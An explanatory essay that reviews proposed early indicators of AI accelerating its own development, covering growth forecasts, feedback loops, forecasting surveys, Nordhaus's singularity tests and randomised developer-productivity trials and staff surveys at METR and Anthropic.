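# Early indicators of whether AI will speed up its own development, from software to chip factories

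## The disagreement about acceleration and what an early indicator must do

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It is already common. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Forecasters disagree about what follows. Some expect AI to speed up its own development, and then technology in general, to an unprecedented pace. Others expect AI to be another useful technology like those before it. An early indicator is a quantity that people can measure before any large acceleration and that should differ depending on which forecast is right. Candidates range from the time a programmer needs to finish a task to the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work.

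People usually describe the disagreement in terms of economic growth. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin told Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy, that some thoughtful people expect AI at its peak to add about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000% a year or more. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. An extra 0.3 points would shorten that to about 30 years, and 1,000% growth would shorten it to three and a half months.

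Published estimates cover much of the range between these figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists a projection of less than 0.04 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, estimates of about 0.07 points by the economist Daron Acemoglu and 0.5 to 1.3 points by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu and the Aghion–Bunel team use the same formula but get different answers because their assumptions differ. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year, a growth rate of 100%, or a tenth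 of Wiblin's upper figure. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments to growth of this kind and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still thought high confidence in it unwarranted.

Most economists forecast growth near the bottom of the range. The median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. Karger and colleagues also asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would outperform all software engineers and run businesses like a competent chief executive. Under that assumption, their median forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

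The dispute is only partly about how good AI will get. When Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in experts' long-run forecasts, beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI explained more of it than beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Cotra saw a similar pattern on a conference panel, where about seven in ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and eight in ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. The useful measurements are therefore those that show how much output a given level of AI capability produces, since better models alone will not settle the dispute.

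### Two readings of economic history

Cotra thinks each side leans on a simple prior, meaning a belief it holds before looking at the details of AI.

People who expect little change point to the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, radio, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them was followed by a lasting rise in the growth rate. Many economists conclude that new technology keeps growth at 2%, and that growth would have slowed without it. AI may then be the next technology that sustains that rate.

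People who expect a great deal of change start from a much longer record. Cotra estimates that the economy grew perhaps 0.1% a year around 3000 BC, doubling about every 700 years. Growth was still well below 1% before the Industrial Revolution. On this reading, 2% growth is recent and very high, and it came from a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots, the loop could run again without waiting for humans to be born and grow up.

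Both priors have weak points. The sceptics reasonably consider growth estimates for the ancient world too unreliable to be strong evidence, though both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth a lot. The 2% record comes entirely from a period in which humans did the research, so it is weak evidence about growth in a period when they don't.

In Cotra's account, the two sides remain apart because each can also explain away the other's view. Sceptics have watched people wrongly predict a productivity boom from every big invention, so they are not persuaded by a plausible story about robots building robots. Believers think sceptics say "there will be bottlenecks" by reflex. When believers examine a particular bottleneck, they conclude that it might keep growth below 1,000%, but they see no reason it would hold growth to 2%, or even 10%.

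### Measuring output where people use AI most

Wiblin observed that sharing theoretical arguments had not persuaded anyone, and asked what data people could collect as early as possible. Cotra began with software, where researchers had already run a randomised trial of programmers with and without AI. She wanted many more such trials, including internal ones in which AI companies give some teams a new model earlier than others. More generally, she proposed finding the places where AI adoption has gone deepest and measuring the speed-up in actual output. For example, one could check whether a solar panel factory that had thoroughly adopted AI was making panels faster or making better ones.

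Wiblin then asked whether the same could work for chip manufacturing, which may be the most difficult kind of manufacturing. He allowed that a simpler product, such as solar panels, might give earlier notice. Cotra agreed about chips and said she ultimately cares about the AI production stack, meaning everything needed to make AI: software, chip design, chip manufacturing, and the machines that make chips. She focuses on the stack because the people who expect very fast change expect it at about the time when AI has fully automated the making of more AI. She would also watch heavy users of AI elsewhere for lessons that carry over.

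Output is a better measure than test scores. Cotra noted that benchmarks consistently overestimate real-world performance, because their tasks are clean and self-contained while real work is messy. But her formula is open to selection bias, because the factories and firms that adopt AI first probably also have good managers, new equipment and money to spend, and many of them would have improved anyway. A rise in output at an early adopter is weak evidence of AI's effect without an estimate of what the same plant would have produced without AI.

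### The three feedback loops

In a feedback loop, better AI improves something that in turn makes AI better or more plentiful. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, which increases the number of chips rather than their quality.

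| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough chance that progress accelerates, taking the loop alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip and toolmaking companies | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months | 65% |
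| Chip production | All labour that builds and runs chip factories, including mining and transport | Building new factories: years | 80% |

They expect AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software should come first because it is entirely digital, and AI companies can study their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, the tasks are more varied, and experiments have to happen in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

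The percentages are estimates of how likely it is that, once AI has automated a loop, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. If it does, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. For factories the case is almost arithmetic, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design then pushes output past double. For software it depends on how fast good ideas run out. Forethought puts the odds at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops together. These are rough judgements by three people who set aside regulation and conflict, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

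The delays deserve at least as much attention, because Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A loop that has to wait for a new factory is far from meeting this condition.

Because a software acceleration would come first, seeing no effect of AI on chip factories by 2027 would be only weak evidence against it. That result would be much more informative about whether the physical part of the stack could follow. Forethought considers it quite possible that the software loop fades out but the combined loops still accelerate later, so the physical part could matter even then. Some quantities also belong to more than one category. For example, when engineers find and fix the causes of chip failures on a wafer, their research increases the number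 of working chips a factory ships without any new construction.

### Uplift, acceleration and bottlenecks

People often use "speed-up" for several different things, including uplift and acceleration. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, such as when one year brings as much progress as two did before. A company can have a lot of uplift but little acceleration if its programmers write code twice as fast while its experiments take as long as ever. Progress can also accelerate without uplift if the company hires more people or buys more compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems).

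Simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster. That share now takes *s*/*k* of a year and the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does half the work of a one-year project eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 years, a speed-up of about 1.8. If AI did that half instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2. The remaining half is a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process.

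Much of the disagreement over growth is about *s*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces economists' low forecasts to their belief in "weak links", production steps that stay slow and hold back everything else. In a paper he discusses, by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040. Optimists think *s* will approach 1, where small increases in *s* raise the speed-up sharply. If AI is a hundred times faster than people at whatever it can do, the speed-up is about 2 when AI covers half the work, 9 when it covers 90%, and 50 when it covers 99%. Optimists should therefore also expect a modest speed-up today, as long as people still do a fair share of the work.

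The formula simplifies by assuming that steps happen one after another and that the mix of work stays fixed. A laboratory with abundant programming capacity would presumably reorganise to use more of it and less of whatever is scarce. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could limit the gains: ideas become harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

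None of this shows whether an acceleration would continue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that some people use it for any feedback and others only for growth faster than exponential.

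Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a fixed level of performance takes little compute. A higher *A* affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. Directly, it makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. Indirectly, it makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research. The acceleration sustains itself when

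(direct elasticity) + (elasticity of capability to *A*) × (elasticity of research progress to capability) > 1.

In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct term alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. It is still unclear how much the second term adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raises AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' self-reported uplift, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and self-reported uplift is weak evidence, but the calculation does frame the dispute in terms of a quantity that AI companies could measure.

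### How an observation tests a forecast

An observation supports one forecast over another to the extent that it was more likely under the one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the fast forecast is right) / (probability of the result if the slow forecast is right).

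A good indicator can move people toward either forecast. Suppose someone gives the fast forecast a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a certain result is 80% likely under the fast forecast and 20% likely under the slow one. If the result appears, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and become 1 to 1, so 20% rises to 50%. If it doesn't appear, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.8, and 20% falls to about 6%.

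A second such result would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. If two laboratories speed up because both have just received the same new chips, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Rival explanations also weaken the evidence. If new equipment alone would have produced the result half the time under the slow forecast, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.6, and the same observation raises the probability from 20% to only 29%.

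National growth figures do badly on this test, at least for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and Wall Street firms expect US growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027 (*Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, The Business Times, 2026). These figures fit the slow forecast. But Cotra, who leans towards the fast side, told Wiblin that AI able to beat the best human experts at any remote computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. Ordinary growth in 2027 would not be much of a surprise on her view either, so it should change few minds.

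A harder problem is that the two sides may not agree on the probabilities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, that new data on AI R&D automation may not resolve the conflict, because each view comes with its own assumptions about how AI research works. If AI writes most of a company's code, one person may conclude that AI is starting to speed up its own development, while another sees a better programming tool. Both sides could state their probabilities before the result comes in, but Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI's effects to spread over decades, suggests in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) that single yes-or-no questions are too narrow for this. He would have each side derive a collection of predictions from its worldview and then judge which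 collection fits what happens better. That takes more human judgement and leaves more room to dispute the result.

### Early evidence and convincing evidence

Cotra told Wiblin that it is hard to find indicators that come early enough to act on and are realistic enough that the other side can't dismiss them. Benchmark scores come first and cost little, but models soon reach the top score on each test, and a perfect score on today's tests would not convince her that a system was dangerous. At the other extreme, an AI company might observe that it was making discoveries faster than before, which she called a "very late but also very clear signal".

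Likelihood ratios show why it is hard for an indicator to be both early and informative. High test scores, rapid adoption and quicker coding are all to be expected if AI is an ordinary good tool, so they are almost as likely under the slow forecast as under the fast one. A result that is nearly impossible under the slow forecast, such as ten years of AI progress in one, can appear only once the acceleration is under way, when there may be little time left. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated nearly all AI R&D, progress that would otherwise have taken a decade or more might fit into a year or two, or even six months. The companies would also see such a result first and might not disclose it.

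AI companies' internal records may provide an indicator well before AI affects the wider economy. In their conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, to imagine having full access to these records and seeing AI systems rapidly gain authority: working at the level of a team leader, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He answered that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. However, the records would show how much a company trusts AI, and it could hand its decisions to AI without getting anything done faster.

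## Forecasts that said in advance what acceleration would look like

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, attempts to define what would count as acceleration in AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put questions to 18 people. Eight were experts in forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning. The other ten were superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or scored very well on a public forecasting platform.

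### A threefold acceleration

METR defined acceleration in terms of "effective compute", a single number that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The increase in effective compute between an older model and a newer, stronger one is how many times as much compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model, with only the algorithms of their own time and about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, the increase is fourfold.

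Participants then gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a high bar because growth compounds. If effective compute grew fourfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow 64-fold (4³) a year in the later one.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a similar jump in the growth of physical compute was unlikely. They expected the fastest gains in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training.

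The more useful part of the study is what participants said would change their minds. They largely dismissed an obvious candidate, RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take about a day. Many already expected AI to beat human scores on it by 2027, so that result would tell them little. Dismissing it was sensible, since the best AI score reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, where 1 is the level set by human experts, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* That result covers only five of the seven tasks, however.

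Participants responded differently when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median went from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement, and the gap does shrink from 12 points to 2.5. But nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, whose odds rose by a factor of about 2.5. Perhaps the experts expected such systems anyway, or perhaps the median of eight people is too crude to show a shift.

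The groups disagreed again about a third hypothetical, in which an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed even more about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were divided on that, and thought physical barriers and human intervention would limit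 the damage.

METR calls these results suggestive only, since participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. Nobody can measure the threshold directly either, because a team would have to scale up old algorithms to the level of a much newer model, at enormous cost. The definition of "the same performance" also depends on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the relative economic value of the two models. And a company could raise effective compute by buying more chips, so crossing the threshold would not prove that AI had done the research. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027, so it may not be possible to rule out a crossing until 2029.

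### What AI researchers would count as evidence

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the remaining five came from other firms and nonprofits.

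Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They disagreed more about how fast this would happen. Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, and eleven mentioned compute, the most common limit. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched earlier objections turn out false, though some also mentioned that firm believers tend to join the companies in the first place. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

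Ten of the 25 people in the sample came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample is far from random. It is more useful for showing which arguments people make than how many people hold each view.

The interviewers also asked what milestones to watch for and what evidence would change interviewees' minds. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of error-free code, and one company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours. Five answers concerned demonstrations, such as an AI system that trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided. Success in mathematics competitions also came up, although AI had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer.

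Productivity growth and uplift each came up only three times, so most of these milestones describe what AI can do. Someone who expects bottlenecks could see all of those met and still not expect research to speed up. The evidence may also be hard for outsiders to see. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

### Six tests for the whole economy

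William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, approached the question from the other end. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked which economic statistics should move if information technology were about to push growth above 20% a year, his threshold for a "singularity". His argument depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs, above all labour. In his model,

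growth of output = *α* × (growth in the efficiency of capital + growth of capital) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour,

where *α* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, *α* equals capital's share of national income. If capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), *α* climbs towards 1. Production then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can make more of, and growth keeps rising. If substitution is difficult, *α* falls and slow-growing labour sets the pace, however good the computers get.

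Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for productivity growth that official statistics might miss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, now uses three of the six.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result for the US | What the Stanford lab did, as of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear: elasticity close to 1 | Dropped it: too hard to estimate regularly |
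| Productivity growth rises | Failed: growth had slowed since 1970 | Kept it: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Kept it: strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped it: the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Passed | Kept it, as three measures: one strong, two mild |
| Productivity outside information technology shows hidden gains | Failed | Dropped it for now: no regular data |

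The two positive results were weak. Nordhaus extended the trends and found that capital's share would not reach the level that goes with 20% growth until around 2100, and that information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. However, he dated the singularity by extrapolating past trends, and a singularity is by definition a break with those trends. In his simulation, with capital's efficiency rising by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to explode.

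The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added further indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral, and the lab sees nothing decisive. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets, were both rising long before the current AI boom. They rate as strong because the lab compares today's values with 2010 levels, so an old trend counts as evidence if it continues. One of the neutral indicators estimates how each dollar spent on electronics is split between workers and the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If machines could build electronics without people, capital's share would approach 100%, but it is currently flat or falling slightly.

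Economy-wide statistics would react late even if the fast forecast were right. One reason is that a small industry has little effect on the national total. If an industry producing 2% of national output raised its growth from 10% to 20% a year, national growth would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Another reason is that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that personal computers were already common in American offices between 1987 and 1995, when productivity grew by about 1.5% a year.

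Economists disagree about what caused the recent rise in US productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, Fortune (2026) reported. He thought the benefits of AI investment were starting to appear, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. CSIS attributes the recent gains mainly to falling hours of work, whereas output led the acceleration of the 1990s from its first year. The Stanford lab's tracker still rates labour productivity as neutral.

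### Short-range forecasts and their first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get answers sooner with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month and is due to run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They give probabilities and written reasons. Unlike Field and colleagues, the institute found hardly any difference between professions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

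The early results make the panel look too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel about AI-driven research, using LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, as one indicator. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test is very small, though. A reader of the institute's post noted that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

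A spring 2026 survey also asked experts about a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

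Respondents to an AI Digest survey did better. The survey asked 421 people, most of whom expected very powerful AI soon, to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly right, and they also came close on a test of very hard mathematics. Yet Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later, so we evidently can't judge people's long-range views by how well they forecast test scores in the short range. The respondents badly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, when they actually reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the miss, but probably not most of it.

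### Questions that do not settle cleanly

A written forecast at least makes it harder for people to misstate later what they predicted. Nobody on the panel can now claim to have expected 33% all along, and the superforecasters in METR's pilot are on record saying that month-long research projects should change their views. But forecasts can hold people to their predictions only if everyone agrees on what happened, and even careful question writers have had trouble ensuring that.

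LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave about 20% for 2030. A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in 2026 would be too late to count for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2027 a 2% chance mainly because of this waiting period. His forecast would score well even if AI had solved one of the problems, or substantially helped to, by then but the institute had not yet accepted the solution.

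The institute misreported the results of another LEAP question. It first announced that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone could be almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and also almost certain that it will not come true. The institute corrected its wording.

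A forecast can be settled by a benchmark score or, when no instrument can measure the outcome, by a panel's judgment. Fifteen programming problems can settle a bet in an afternoon, but they are a long way from the speed of AI research. Effective compute is much closer to what people disagree about, but a hypothetical panel would have to judge it. A forecasting researcher described the same difficulty with regulatory limits on AI to Field and colleagues: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Another participant suggested measuring how much AI speeds up researchers at the companies that build it, which lies between benchmark scores and effective compute.

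## Productivity of programmers and researchers who use AI

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how AI affects productivity, because assigning AI at random keeps the other advantages of early adopters from skewing the comparison. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

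The slowdown is mostly of historical interest because the AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the developers' mistake about it still matters. They misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves. METR knows of no other study that measured the same quantity in the same people with both a survey and a field experiment.

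### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

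METR thinks the true speedup from AI was probably larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

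METR also worsened the problem by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard for them to say how long each task took. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which would limit the bias. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, whose productivity gains matter most here.

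If AI helps greatly with some kinds of work, signs of this might appear even among the tasks that developers submitted to METR's experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's analysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These modest estimates make it harder to believe in enormous gains across ordinary programming in late 2025, though they don't cover the tasks that developers kept back.

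Comparing work done with and without AI becomes less reliable as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for this reason, but concludes that newer models materially speed up developers.

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could choose an easier one. If METR repeated this with every new model, it could multiply the ratios to track uplift over time. The result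 would apply only to similar tasks, however, and AI is unusually well suited to tasks with a clear score, such as making a script faster. The pilot also didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI.

An easier approach is to use records that AI tools already keep. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its own technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13× per person. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

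### What users report

It is much easier to ask people how much AI helps them than to measure it, but their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher built it ten times as fast, but if they would never have bothered to build it by hand, it may add almost nothing to the value of their work.

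Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, for example how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the medians were between 1.4× and 2×. On one of these questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and expected 2.5× for March 2027. March 2025 falls within METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison casts some doubt on the respondents' estimates.

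METR has doubts about the answers. Its staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which is consistent with such enthusiasm.

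Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has polled its own staff several times. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 later reported a median gain of 2× and a mean above 3×, figures that wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted along with a METR researcher's suspicion that they were inflated. In March 2026, the median of 130 employees on research teams was 4× with Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

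The figures 1.5, 2, 4 and 12 come from different groups and mix medians with means, so they are not reliable evidence of steep growth. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's chat system, that METR saw while assessing the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not an acceleration of the whole company. METR also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, including many they would never have done by hand.

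Surveys can also err in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI R&D. The model had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

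METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several faults with the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero had to give the same answer. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule a high danger level in or out, and the table containing the question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR noted in the summary of its original review that one of the five had never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

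METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence outside the survey, including its own tests. It recommends that future surveys use neutral wording, ask more people and let them give any percentage. For surveys of uplift, it also suggests asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than the users.

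### Records of work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes several records of finished work, which don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

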